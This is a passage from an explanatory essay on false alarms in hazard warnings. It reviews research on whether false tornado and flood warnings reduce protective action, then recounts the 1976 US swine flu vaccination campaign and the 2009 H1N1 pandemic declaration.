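In Bolton and Katok's game, an unprotected loss cost the player only ten cents. Larger stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect, since people have more reason to heed a doubtful warning when their lives depend on it, but also more reason to look for an excuse to ignore it when the precaution means leaving home or closing a business.

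Quick feedback probably makes the cry-wolf effect look milder than it would be for rare events. Roads froze on nearly a third of nights and half the seasons were extreme, so participants who had begun to doubt the warnings soon saw some of them come true. Someone warned of a disaster that happens once in a century will usually see only false alarms. Missed events also made people more cautious in the UK experiment, but a real disaster can do that only for people who survive it and can prepare for the next. On the other hand, public warnings may come years apart, not minutes apart as in the experiments, so people may forget the early false alarms.

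A computer also issued most of these warnings, and participants had no reason to suspect it of exaggerating to win money or attention. No rival kept reminding them of the computer's mistakes.

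## Whether people ignore real disaster warnings after false ones

Ignoring a real tornado or flood warning can be fatal, and people have often had years to judge the record of the forecasters who issue it. Researchers disagree about whether earlier false alarms make people ignore such warnings. Tornadoes kill more people in places where warnings are often false alarms, but surveys of what people did when warned give conflicting results. False alarms may well weaken the response in some places, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

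### Deaths where tornado warnings often fail

The best-known evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used regression to test whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people where the false alarm ratio was high, holding other factors constant. When the local ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between places, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

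These are large effects, but casualty records don't show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. Simmons and Sutter inferred that from the deaths, and places with high false alarm ratios may be more dangerous for other reasons. Most American tornado deaths occur in the Southeast, partly because so many people there live in mobile homes, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). Among the people Lim and colleagues surveyed there, the average county false alarm ratio was 87% to 88%, compared with about 75% nationally. More people would die in the Southeast than elsewhere even if everyone responded to warnings in the same way. Simmons and Sutter's regression accounted for the strength of each tornado, how common tornadoes were and how much notice people had, but it couldn't account for differences that nobody measured.

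Simmons and Sutter also found that the lives saved by longer notice roughly equalled the lives lost to false alarms. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. The service has since put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms, and Lim and colleagues cite figures showing that the false alarm ratio, the probability of detection and the average notice have all fallen since 2012. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms. By the 2009 estimates, however, the lives saved through a better response to warnings would roughly equal those lost through missed and late warnings.

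### What people did when warned

Trainor and colleagues studied behavior more directly by asking 804 people, in a telephone survey, what they did about a recent tornado or tornado warning in their county. The survey covered 17 events, and interviewers finished calling within a month of each one. They then compared the answers with each county's actual false alarm ratio, averaged over three years.

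People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. For every ten percentage points on the ratio, the odds that a person had done anything were about 18% lower. If 80% of households acted in one county, the model would predict about 73% in an otherwise similar county with a ratio 20 points higher. The difference was larger for taking shelter, the response that matters most in a tornado. The odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower for every ten points on the ratio. The odds of looking for more information or protecting property were about 24% lower.

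Trainor and colleagues called this the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, but they urged readers to treat it cautiously, partly because the response rate was 11%. The interviewers tried each number at most four times, rather than the more usual 10 to 12, to finish quickly. People over 65 made up 31% of the sample but 13% of the population in those counties.

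A more serious problem is that everyone in a county has the same actual false-alarm ratio, so on this question the survey compares 17 counties, however many people it reached in each. Some of the counties had just been hit by tornadoes near the top of the scale, others by very weak ones, and two had received only false alarms. The regression did not control for tornado strength, although people are surely more likely to shelter from a violent tornado. The three-year average also included the year of the event, so if a county's latest warning was false, its ratio was higher and its residents had less to shelter from.

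Lim and colleagues found that neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings it had received predicted whether people acted on an alert. In July and August 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, two of mobile home residents and two of other residents. They asked whether people had responded physically to a tornado alert, for example by going to a safe place or collecting supplies. They used postcodes to match each person to the county's false alarm ratio over the previous five years.

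This result is unlikely to mean simply that the surveys were too small to detect an effect. Lim and colleagues analysed the surveys in two pairs. For every ten-point rise in the ratio, they estimated that the odds of acting were 6% higher in one pair and 3% higher in the other. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the odds might have been as much as 3% lower in the first pair and 6% lower in the second. Both figures are well below the 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues estimated, although a drop of about 6% is also within that estimate's margin of error.

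However, the county false-alarm ratios in the Southeast were poor measures of what people had experienced. The average respondent's county had received only 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. If 87% of a county's warnings are false in the long run, the chance that all 12 or 13 will be false is about one in six, so many of the counties with a ratio of 100% may have been no different from their neighbours. Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

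Older studies of other hazards mostly agree with Lim and colleagues. According to Trainor and colleagues, Dow and Cutter (1998), who studied repeated hurricane evacuation orders, and Benight and others (2004), who studied wildfires in Colorado, found that false alarms did not significantly change people's decisions to protect themselves. They also report that Atwood and Major (1998) found that a failed 1990 earthquake prediction for the New Madrid seismic zone in the central United States had little effect on how people regarded later warnings. Because these studies concern one or two well-publicised failures, they are weak evidence about a place where three in four warnings fail year after year.

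### Actual and perceived false alarm ratios

People often misjudge how common false alarms are, though they ought to have some idea if false alarms teach them to ignore warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area, from 1 for "never" to 10. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of their counties had an actual false alarm ratio above 50%. The actual ratio did not predict the rating once the regression allowed for other factors. In the Southeast, the average estimate was 39%, less than half the actual figure, and the correlation between estimated and actual ratios was about 0.01.

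*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for floods in Japan. The researchers surveyed 997 people in Kyushu, a region with heavy rain and frequent flood warnings. They found no significant relationship between the actual false alarm ratio they calculated for each municipality and the ratio that residents perceived.

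Watanabe and colleagues also tested whether residents were simply using a different definition of a correct warning. They showed people drawings ranging from a slightly swollen river to floodwater inside their own home, and asked at what point the warning would count as correct. Most people accepted a river at a dangerous level, an overflow or a breached levee, even without damage to their own home. But the actual and perceived ratios remained unrelated whichever definition people chose.

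Part of the gap in the American surveys probably arises because respondents were asked how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings was false. The average respondent in the Southeast lived in a county with about 11 false alarms in five years, or roughly two a year. A respondent can accurately call that infrequent even if almost every warning was false. Lim and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask people directly for their county's false alarm ratio.

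People also have little chance to learn the true false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service broadcasts its warnings widely but has no means of telling the public afterwards that one was false, or why, and that it doesn't publicise each area's average ratio. A resident who took shelter may never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away. Japanese warnings cover whole municipalities, and Watanabe and colleagues suggest that residents judge them by conditions near their own homes.

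Without a record to consult, people may judge how common false alarms are from their general opinion of the forecaster. In Trainor and colleagues' regression, people who trusted their local weather providers more rated false alarms as less common. This complicates any claim that false alarms destroy trust, since distrust may also lead people to remember more false alarms.

### Whether perceived false alarms change behaviour

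Even inaccurate perceptions of false alarms could affect behaviour, but studies also conflict on whether they do. In Kyushu, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. Lim and colleagues cite a survey of Nebraska undergraduates by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke (2017) with a similar result for taking shelter from tornadoes. But in Trainor and colleagues' survey, the perceived frequency of false alarms did not predict whether people had acted.

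*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* also reports no significant effect among 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, who received a heavy rain warning during Tropical Storm Yun-yeung in 2023. The researchers compared people who had thought false alarms were common before the storm with otherwise similar people who had not. This is a better test than a simple correlation, because people who think false alarms are common may also differ in age, experience or other ways that affect how they respond. But a sample of 419 could easily miss a modest effect, and the outcome was any of several protective actions, not only evacuation, so the result casts doubt on the Kyushu finding without refuting it.

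In the Southeast, by contrast, people who thought false alarms were more frequent were *more* likely to have acted on a warning. A 20-point increase in the perceived ratio was associated with about 17% higher odds of acting. Lim and colleagues found this puzzling. It is more puzzling because people who rated alerts as more accurate were also more likely to have acted, and the two ratings were almost unrelated. If respondents had understood the questions as a forecaster would, those who thought most alerts were false should have rated them as inaccurate. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and are also readier to take shelter. The perceived ratio would then partly measure attention, and would be weak evidence of how false alarms affect behavior.

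In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) studied how warning errors affect behaviour through trust. According to Lim and colleagues' summary, they found that both false alarms and missed events lowered trust in the National Weather Service and weakened people's intentions to respond to future tornadoes. If so, forecasters who issue fewer warnings to avoid false alarms will also lose trust, because they will miss more tornadoes. But the responses were hypothetical, and trust predicted behaviour poorly in the road-salting experiment.

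### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different measures of false alarms and different outcomes:

| Study | Where the actual ratio was higher | Where the perceived ratio was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | No clear difference | More protective action |
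| Watanabe and colleagues | No clear difference in the perceived ratio | Less evacuation |
| *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* | Not measured | No clear difference |

The studies may conflict partly because they define a response differently. Lim and colleagues grouped collecting supplies with going to a safe place, whereas Trainor and colleagues separated sheltering from other actions and found that sheltering fell the most. False alarms might therefore lead people to take a smaller or later precaution without ignoring the warning altogether. Lim and colleagues also asked people how false alarms would affect them. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its instructions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. When a tornado is minutes away, the time spent looking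 for information can cancel the benefit of listening more closely. Lim and colleagues also cite research on the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, where residents used to frequent false alarms were slow to respond. Such a delay would raise the death toll, but a survey that asked only whether people had acted could miss it.

People's reasons for not acting are also hard to interpret as evidence of whether earlier false alarms affected them. In the southeastern surveys, 1,341 people said they had not thought the storm was a threat, 868 said previous experience had suggested they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. Only the last group plainly distrusted the warning, but the second group's "previous experience" may well have included false alarms, which the survey had no question about.

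The range of false alarm ratios in each survey may matter too. Trainor and colleagues compared counties from Minnesota to Mississippi, while nearly all the southeastern counties that Lim and colleagues studied had very high ratios. People might respond differently to warnings that are false half the time than to warnings that are false nine times in ten, but hardly notice the difference between nine in ten and all of them. If so, both findings could be correct for the places surveyed. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. That is reasonable in the Southeast, where the ratio is already so high that one more false alarm changes little, but it would be riskier where people are used to warnings that usually come true.

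None of this explains how the actual false alarm ratio could influence people who don't know what it is. They might learn from experience without keeping count, as people learn which colleagues are usually late. Or the ratio might have no influence, and happen to be high in places where people are less likely to take shelter for other reasons. Surveying people only once can't distinguish these explanations. Trainor and colleagues recommend interviewing the same people before and after an event, which would show whether their behaviour changes after a false alarm. They also suggest studying the order of events, since a false alarm that follows a real tornado may have a different effect from the fifth false alarm in a row. Most of their own respondents had just seen a warning come true, which may be why so few complained of false alarms.

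### When people know why the warning was given

Many people feel relieved rather than angry after a false alarm. In the southeastern surveys, respondents said they felt more relief and gratitude, less fear, and no more anger when a tornado warning proved false than they had during the warning. In Kyushu, people reported feeling more pleased and at ease after a false flood warning. Among those who felt this way, believing that false alarms were common reduced evacuation less than it did among other people.

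Watanabe and colleagues therefore suggest that officials change how they talk about false alarms. The usual Japanese word for one is *karaburi*, a baseball term for a swing that misses the ball. The researchers would prefer *suburi*, a practice swing, so that people see an unnecessary evacuation as a rehearsal for a necessary one. This might help, but the survey doesn't show that it would. People interested in disaster preparation were more likely to feel positive about false alarms, and they may be more willing to evacuate anyway. Persuading other people to feel relieved after a false alarm would not necessarily make them more willing to evacuate.

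Other researchers put more weight on explaining the warning. In 2026 the authorities in Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency and ordered evacuations because of a forecast of enormous waves. Hundreds of people left their homes. One buoy recorded a wave of about ten metres, but there was little damage on shore, and commentators asked whether the authorities had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick reply in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that the forecast of a severe swell was correct. The damage depended on the tide, the shape of the coast and other local details that are much harder to predict.

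They write that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond, as long as people understand the basis for the warning. They want officials to publish a review after each emergency, as California requires, explaining what happened and why they acted as they did. Such a review could plausibly help people tell an honest warning from a careless one, a distinction many of Trainor and colleagues' respondents drew when describing a false alarm. But whether those respondents thought of false alarms as justified or unjustified did not predict whether they had taken protective action. Players in Bolton and Katok's laboratory experiment also gained less from an explanation of the advice than from seeing the probability. No field study described here compared people who received an explanation with similar people who did not.

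An explanation may also fail if people distrust whoever gives it. In April 2026, when a cyclone threatened New Zealand's North Island, some councils in Hawke's Bay declared emergencies, but one local mayor refused to join them and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues see this as a loss of trust in institutions more than fatigue with warnings. People who see emergency declarations as political may dismiss the next one even if they have never experienced a false alarm.

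## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came. The vaccine probably gave several hundred of them a paralysing illness, and many politicians, doctors and journalists came to remember the campaign as a fiasco. A false alarm does more damage when the precaution injures people than when it only inconveniences them, as an unnecessary storm evacuation usually does, because no disaster occurs that could justify the injuries.

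Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) reconstructs the decisions from official files and interviews with as many participants as they could reach. The participants were recalling a failure, so their memories of having had doubts deserve some caution.

### From Fort Dix to the White House

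In January 1976 many soldiers caught respiratory infections at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army training centre that held 19,000 people, according to *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006). Most of the influenza there came from the strain then in general circulation, but on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a different virus in four soldiers. One of them had refused hospital treatment, gone on an overnight hike and died. The virus was a type normally found in pigs, and experts believed that a similar one had caused the 1918 pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts that pandemic's American death toll at 546,000, with the most deaths among young, healthy people.

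Blood tests suggested that the virus had spread from person to person and infected as many as 500 recruits, although investigators confirmed only 13 cases of illness. Few people under 50 would have had any immunity to it. But searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad found no further spread.

CDC's advisory committee on immunization met on 10 March. Most members later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures at the meeting. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, nobody there equated the virus with the 1918 virus. The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce a vaccine and that the government should plan how to give it.

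Three days later David Sencer, CDC's director, finished a memo for his superiors. He wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter, and that the related virus of 1918 had killed 450,000 Americans. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in hens' eggs and had to secure the eggs within about two weeks, so he described the decision as "go or no go". He recommended spending $134 million on a campaign to immunise all 213 million Americans in three months.

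The warning lost its uncertainty as it moved up through the government. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had treated a possible pandemic as certain, assumed it would be as severe as the 1918 pandemic, and doubled the deaths to allow for a larger population. If a committee member had put the chance of a pandemic at 2%, and the chance of a pandemic being that severe at 2%, the outcome Mathews predicted would have had a probability of 1 in 2,500.

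President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked whether anyone objected to mass vaccination. Nobody spoke. He offered to hear any doubts in private and waited for a short time in the Oval Office. He then appeared before the press with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and announced that he was asking Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American. Congress approved the money within three weeks.

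### Insurance and a late start

Officials had hoped to begin vaccinating in July, but on 25 June an insurance industry representative told them that no company would insure the vaccine's manufacturers against lawsuits. The insurers worried less about losing cases than about the cost of defending them, because with 200 million doses, even groundless claims could overwhelm them. The manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine until someone else took on the risk.

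Congress had little sympathy for either industry until the beginning of August, when newspapers reported that a respiratory disease had killed people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu was a possible cause for four days, until CDC ruled it out on 5 August. By then a liability bill was well advanced in Congress, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the new law, anyone injured by the vaccine had to claim against the federal government, which could then seek to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

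Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic. The local health department and nine states suspended vaccinations, and news agencies began counting deaths across the country. Donald Millar, who managed the campaign at CDC, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day. If a million people of that age were vaccinated, at least 100 would die within a day by coincidence. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that CDC should have published such figures before the campaign, because a cluster like Pittsburgh's was almost bound to occur. Within days the local health department and five of the states announced they would resume, and the other four promised to follow. The number of people vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million during the scare to 6.4 million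 a month later.

### Guillain-Barré syndrome and the halt

In the third week of November, a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. In this disease, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. About a quarter of patients need intensive care for respiratory failure, 10% to 20% are left with a permanent disability and about 4% die within a year, according to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination on Risk*. The syndrome often follows an infection, and *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza* puts its normal rate at about two cases per 100,000 people a year, so some vaccinated people would have developed it without the vaccine.

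CDC showed no interest in a single case, but reports of seven more soon arrived from Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. When CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states, the syndrome appeared to be more common among vaccinated people. This did not convince all of Sencer's advisers, but they agreed that people should know about the risk before consenting to the vaccine, and nobody could yet say how large it was. On 16 December, Ford agreed to suspend the campaign, and it never resumed on a large scale.

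In eleven weeks the campaign had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, twice as many people as had ever received influenza vaccine in one season. Later accounts put the total at 43 million or 45 million. Since the Fort Dix outbreak, doctors had found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and Millar argue that if the virus had been spreading, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the small risk of the syndrome. This is very likely true, and it explains why a side effect that could be tolerable in a pandemic could ruin a vaccination campaign when no pandemic came.

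### The vaccine's risk and the feared pandemic

By January 1977, CDC's data suggested that vaccination had multiplied the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by eleven, though the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, gives a similar figure of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. At that rate, vaccinating 40 million people would cause about 400 extra cases, and CDC's estimate implies about 20 deaths. Doctors were watching for the syndrome unusually closely, so some of the increase might only have reflected better reporting. Sencer and Millar say that epidemiologists debated this but reached a consensus that the excess appeared to be real.

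Research on later influenza vaccines has found a much smaller risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, or none. *Vaccine Hesitancy* describes results ranging from no proven link to one extra case per million. An Italian study, *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, estimated two to five per million. *Interpretation of vaccine associated neurological adverse events* cites two combined analyses in which the risk was 15% and 22% higher among vaccinated people, though the 15% increase could easily be due to chance. Studies of other vaccines can't show that the 1976 vaccine was harmless.

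At the 1976 rate, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of the syndrome and 100 deaths. The 1957 pandemic, which was far milder than the one in 1918, killed more than 60,000 Americans. If vaccination could have prevented half the deaths in a similar pandemic, the cost-loss rule, counting deaths alone, would favour vaccinating everyone if the chance of such a pandemic was above 100/30,000, or about 1 in 300. Even the 2% estimate given by some committee members was well above that threshold.

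This calculation compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus reappeared. Compared with that plan, vaccinating everyone in advance would save only the people who would die before delayed vaccinations could protect them. If there were 3,000 such people, the threshold would rise from 1 in 300 to 1 in 30, or about 3%, within the range of the committee's private estimates. The decision therefore depended heavily on how quickly the country could vaccinate people once an outbreak began.

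### Neustadt and Fineberg's diagnosis

Neustadt and Fineberg accept that Ford wanted to protect public health and reject the common suspicion that he launched the campaign to win votes. They think the experts were overconfident in theories based on very little evidence. In February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, citing those of 1946, 1957 and 1968. Sencer recalled a committee member arguing that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. But scientists had only been able to isolate influenza viruses since the 1930s, and had seen two or three pandemics in that time. A historical review that Neustadt and Fineberg cite found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years.

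They also criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturers needed an answer in March because of the egg supply, but the decision to inject could have waited. By putting both into one proposal, Sencer gave his superiors two weeks to consider a campaign larger than any a government agency had attempted. Some of Ford's advisers felt that he couldn't refuse, because the memo would leak and he would appear to be risking lives to save money.

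Nobody stated what would make the government stop or reconsider. In March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, asked when the government would switch from preparing to immunise everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. According to the New York Times reporter who was present, Alexander got no answer. Neustadt and Fineberg want officials to state, before any such programme begins, what evidence would make them change course, what it would have to be about, by when they would need it, and what they would do instead.

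In July, Ford asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought a pandemic less likely, because months had passed without another outbreak. But officials had also called the probability unknown in March, so Cooper's answer gave Ford no reason to change his mind. Neustadt and Fineberg would prefer experts to state even rough, subjective probabilities, though many of the doctors they interviewed considered this unprofessional.

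Almost everyone except Kilbourne had thought there would probably be no pandemic, yet officials hardly planned for that outcome. The head of CDC's monitoring system expected the vaccine to cause some neurological complications and thought three were likely, including Guillain-Barré syndrome. Nobody worked out what to do if a few such complications appeared but swine flu did not. One of Sencer's staff remembered foreseeing in March that critics would accuse them of "crying wolf" if no pandemic came.

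Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have ordered the vaccine, prepared the states to give it, and announced in advance what would start the injections, such as a second outbreak of a given size. If no outbreak followed, the government would have wasted some money on unused vaccine but injured no one.

### Whether officials could have waited

Sencer and Millar reply that waiting could have led to many deaths. In earlier pandemics, manufacturers didn't have time to make much vaccine before the disease spread. In 1976 they did, and public health officials feared that if they waited for the virus to reappear, it would spread faster than they could vaccinate. CDC staff estimated that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months and that immunity would take another two weeks to develop, while a pandemic strain could become widespread in less than two months. A quiet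 summer wouldn't have ruled out a pandemic either. Sencer and Millar point out that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne also stands by his position that people needed the vaccine immediately.

The pace of the actual campaign gives this argument some support. CDC's specialists had never expected to reach more than 150 million people, which would have taken more than 23 weeks at 6.4 million a week. Supporters of waiting replied that a visible outbreak would have brought out volunteers and made people eager for the vaccine. One state health commissioner claimed that he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks. Sabin, who had turned against immediate vaccination by June, proposed training local volunteers who could immunise a whole area in a day or two.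 Nobody tested whether either timetable was realistic.

The case for mass vaccination was much weaker in October than in March. The dispute over insurance had forced officials to wait, and by the time vaccination began, nearly eight months had passed since the discovery at Fort Dix, including the southern hemisphere's winter, without another outbreak. Starting in October also lost much of the advantage of acting early, because even at its best pace the campaign would not have reached 150 million people until March. Other governments had seen the same evidence and planned less. Britain arranged vaccination for high-risk groups and a small stockpile, while Canada's advisers recommended vaccinating about half the population.

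Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to begin immunising on the evidence from Fort Dix is "worthy of serious question and debate", and that Ford's personal sponsorship made the campaign harder to change or stop. But they maintain that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact, and that the campaign's $137 million was trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. That comparison leaves out the people whom the vaccine injured. Their account of the warning is also generous to CDC. They write that its presentation deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but Sencer's memo gave that pandemic's death toll in the second item on its list of facts.

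Fear of blame also discouraged officials from waiting. John Seal, an official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled that he or a colleague had warned Sencer that if people died while stockpiled vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would conclude that officials had done nothing. A missed pandemic seemed worse to the officials than a false alarm, but they were thinking of the money a false alarm would waste and not of the possibility that it could paralyse people.

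### What the campaign did to later public health

Califano removed Sencer in February 1977, and the news came out during a public meeting about whether to release some of the suspended vaccine. Many people there saw it as punishment for the swine flu campaign. Califano's department thought the campaign had made Sencer less effective, but also that his more than ten years running CDC had been too long. Sencer's successor had been one of his assistant directors. Ford had lost the presidential election in November, but Neustadt and Fineberg say swine flu was not much of an issue in it.

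The campaign also affected compensation law, though the problem of liability for vaccine injuries predated it. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award against the manufacturer Wyeth for not adequately warning a family about the risks of its polio vaccine. In January 1976, before anyone had identified the virus at Fort Dix, CDC had already proposed legislation on vaccine injuries. The campaign forced Congress to act, but the law it passed covered only swine flu vaccine. The law also required the health department to report to Congress on permanent alternatives. Califano chose to offer an analysis of them without a recommendation, and the question was still unresolved when Neustadt and Fineberg ended their study in March 1978.

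Claims that the campaign made people less willing to be vaccinated rest on much weaker evidence. Sencer and Millar believe that the manufacturers' demand for legal protection persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine, but they offer no surveys. In a Gallup poll published at the end of August, 53% of Americans said they intended to be vaccinated, but a single poll can't show whether the demand had put anyone off. In later polls, that share fell from mid-October, after the deaths in Pittsburgh. Yet Pittsburgh went on to vaccinate nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia, so local conditions may have mattered more than the scare.

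None of these figures measures what people did after the campaign ended. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that CDC would be accused of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine. They had good evidence that CDC had lost standing in Washington. A television science reporter told them that it had been almost the last federal agency his profession trusted, and some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed at a new influenza programme, which would have paid for annual vaccination of high-risk groups, because it came from the people responsible for swine flu. But Califano had endorsed the programme, and about two-thirds of the states were willing to take part.

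Neustadt and Fineberg admitted that nobody had good information about the campaign's effect on the wider public. They thought it might have helped on balance, since millions of people may have heard of influenza vaccination for the first time. Sencer and Millar, writing almost thirty years later, give no vaccination rates for the years after the campaign. To show lasting harm, researchers would need to compare uptake of both influenza vaccine and unrelated vaccines before and after 1976, then rule out other causes of any fall.

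## The 2009 influenza pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

In 2009 a new influenza virus spread around the world, as experts had feared one would in 1976, but it killed far fewer people than many governments had prepared for. Some of those governments had ordered enough vaccine for most of their citizens, but few of them wanted it. By early 2010, politicians and journalists were accusing the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, of exaggerating the pandemic or even faking it. A forecaster would count the warning as correct because a pandemic followed, but many people remember it as a false alarm because they had expected a catastrophe.

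### How WHO came to declare a pandemic

WHO had spent years preparing for a different virus, the bird flu H5N1, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Its planners therefore had a very deadly pandemic in mind. The fullest account of what happened instead is WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), by an expert committee it convened to review its performance. The chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had investigated the 1976 vaccination campaign with Neustadt.

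The new virus, a type of H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009. WHO tracked it on a six-phase scale whose top two phases depended on geography. Phase 5 meant the virus was spreading between people in two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, meant it had also become established in a second region. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, declared Phase 5 on 29 April, when laboratories had confirmed 148 cases in nine countries. "It really is all of humanity that is under threat during a pandemic," she told reporters. She declared Phase 6 on 11 June, with more than 26,000 confirmed cases in over 70 countries.

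Chan also said in June that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least in its early days, and that most patients were recovering fully, often without treatment. The most alarming evidence came from Mexico. Of 899 patients in hospital there between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. But hospital records can't show how dangerous an infection is, because people with mild cases stay at home, and in June nobody knew how many mild cases there were. For the United States, *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017) gives later estimates of 43 to 89 million infections and about 12,000 deaths. On those figures, the virus killed between one in 3,600 and one in 7,400 of the Americans it infected.

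### The disputed definition

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website said that influenza pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO then removed the phrase without announcing the change, and the new text said a pandemic could be mild or severe. Five weeks later, WHO declared a pandemic. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and politician, argued that WHO could not have made the declaration without the new definition. A WHO spokeswoman said the old wording had been a mistake.

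The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national politicians from 47 countries that is separate from the European Union, asked the British MP Paul Flynn to investigate. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) agreed with Wodarg that WHO had dropped severity as a criterion, although the wording he quotes comes from the website. Fineberg's committee found that WHO's official definition had always depended on spread alone, and attributed the website's wording to confusion between pandemics in general and the expected H5N1 pandemic. If the committee is right, WHO would have reached Phase 6 on the same day under the old wording.

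The critics still had a point, because WHO based its declaration only on how far the virus had spread, yet the declaration set off measures designed for a deadly one. Klaus Stöhr, who ran WHO's pandemic preparedness until 2007, said the planning he took part in had always assumed a severe event. Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine manufacturers, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. China, Britain, Japan and about a dozen other countries had urged WHO to be cautious about declaring a pandemic, for fear of causing panic.

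### Forecasts and vaccine orders

In August 2009 the US president's science advisers described a possible scenario in which 30,000 to 90,000 Americans would die. The midpoint of that range is five times the later estimate of 12,000 deaths.

Flynn writes that Britain's health department announced that about 65,000 deaths "were to be expected", but the country had recorded 360 by January 2010. The department had published a planning range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, with 65,000 as the worst case. The forecast was poor, since even the bottom of the range proved too high. But Flynn left out the uncertainty by quoting only the top figure as a prediction, as the US health secretary had in 1976 when he wrote that swine flu would kill a million Americans.

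WHO's estimate that two billion people might catch the virus was also disputed. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, quotes the risk researcher Gerd Gigerenzer, who said the estimate had no scientific basis. He said that only one or two people in a thousand had been infected during the winter in Australia and New Zealand, but that rate almost certainly counts only confirmed cases. The later American estimate implies that 14% to 29% of the population caught the virus. Two billion was about 29% of the world's population, so WHO's figure was high but not absurd.

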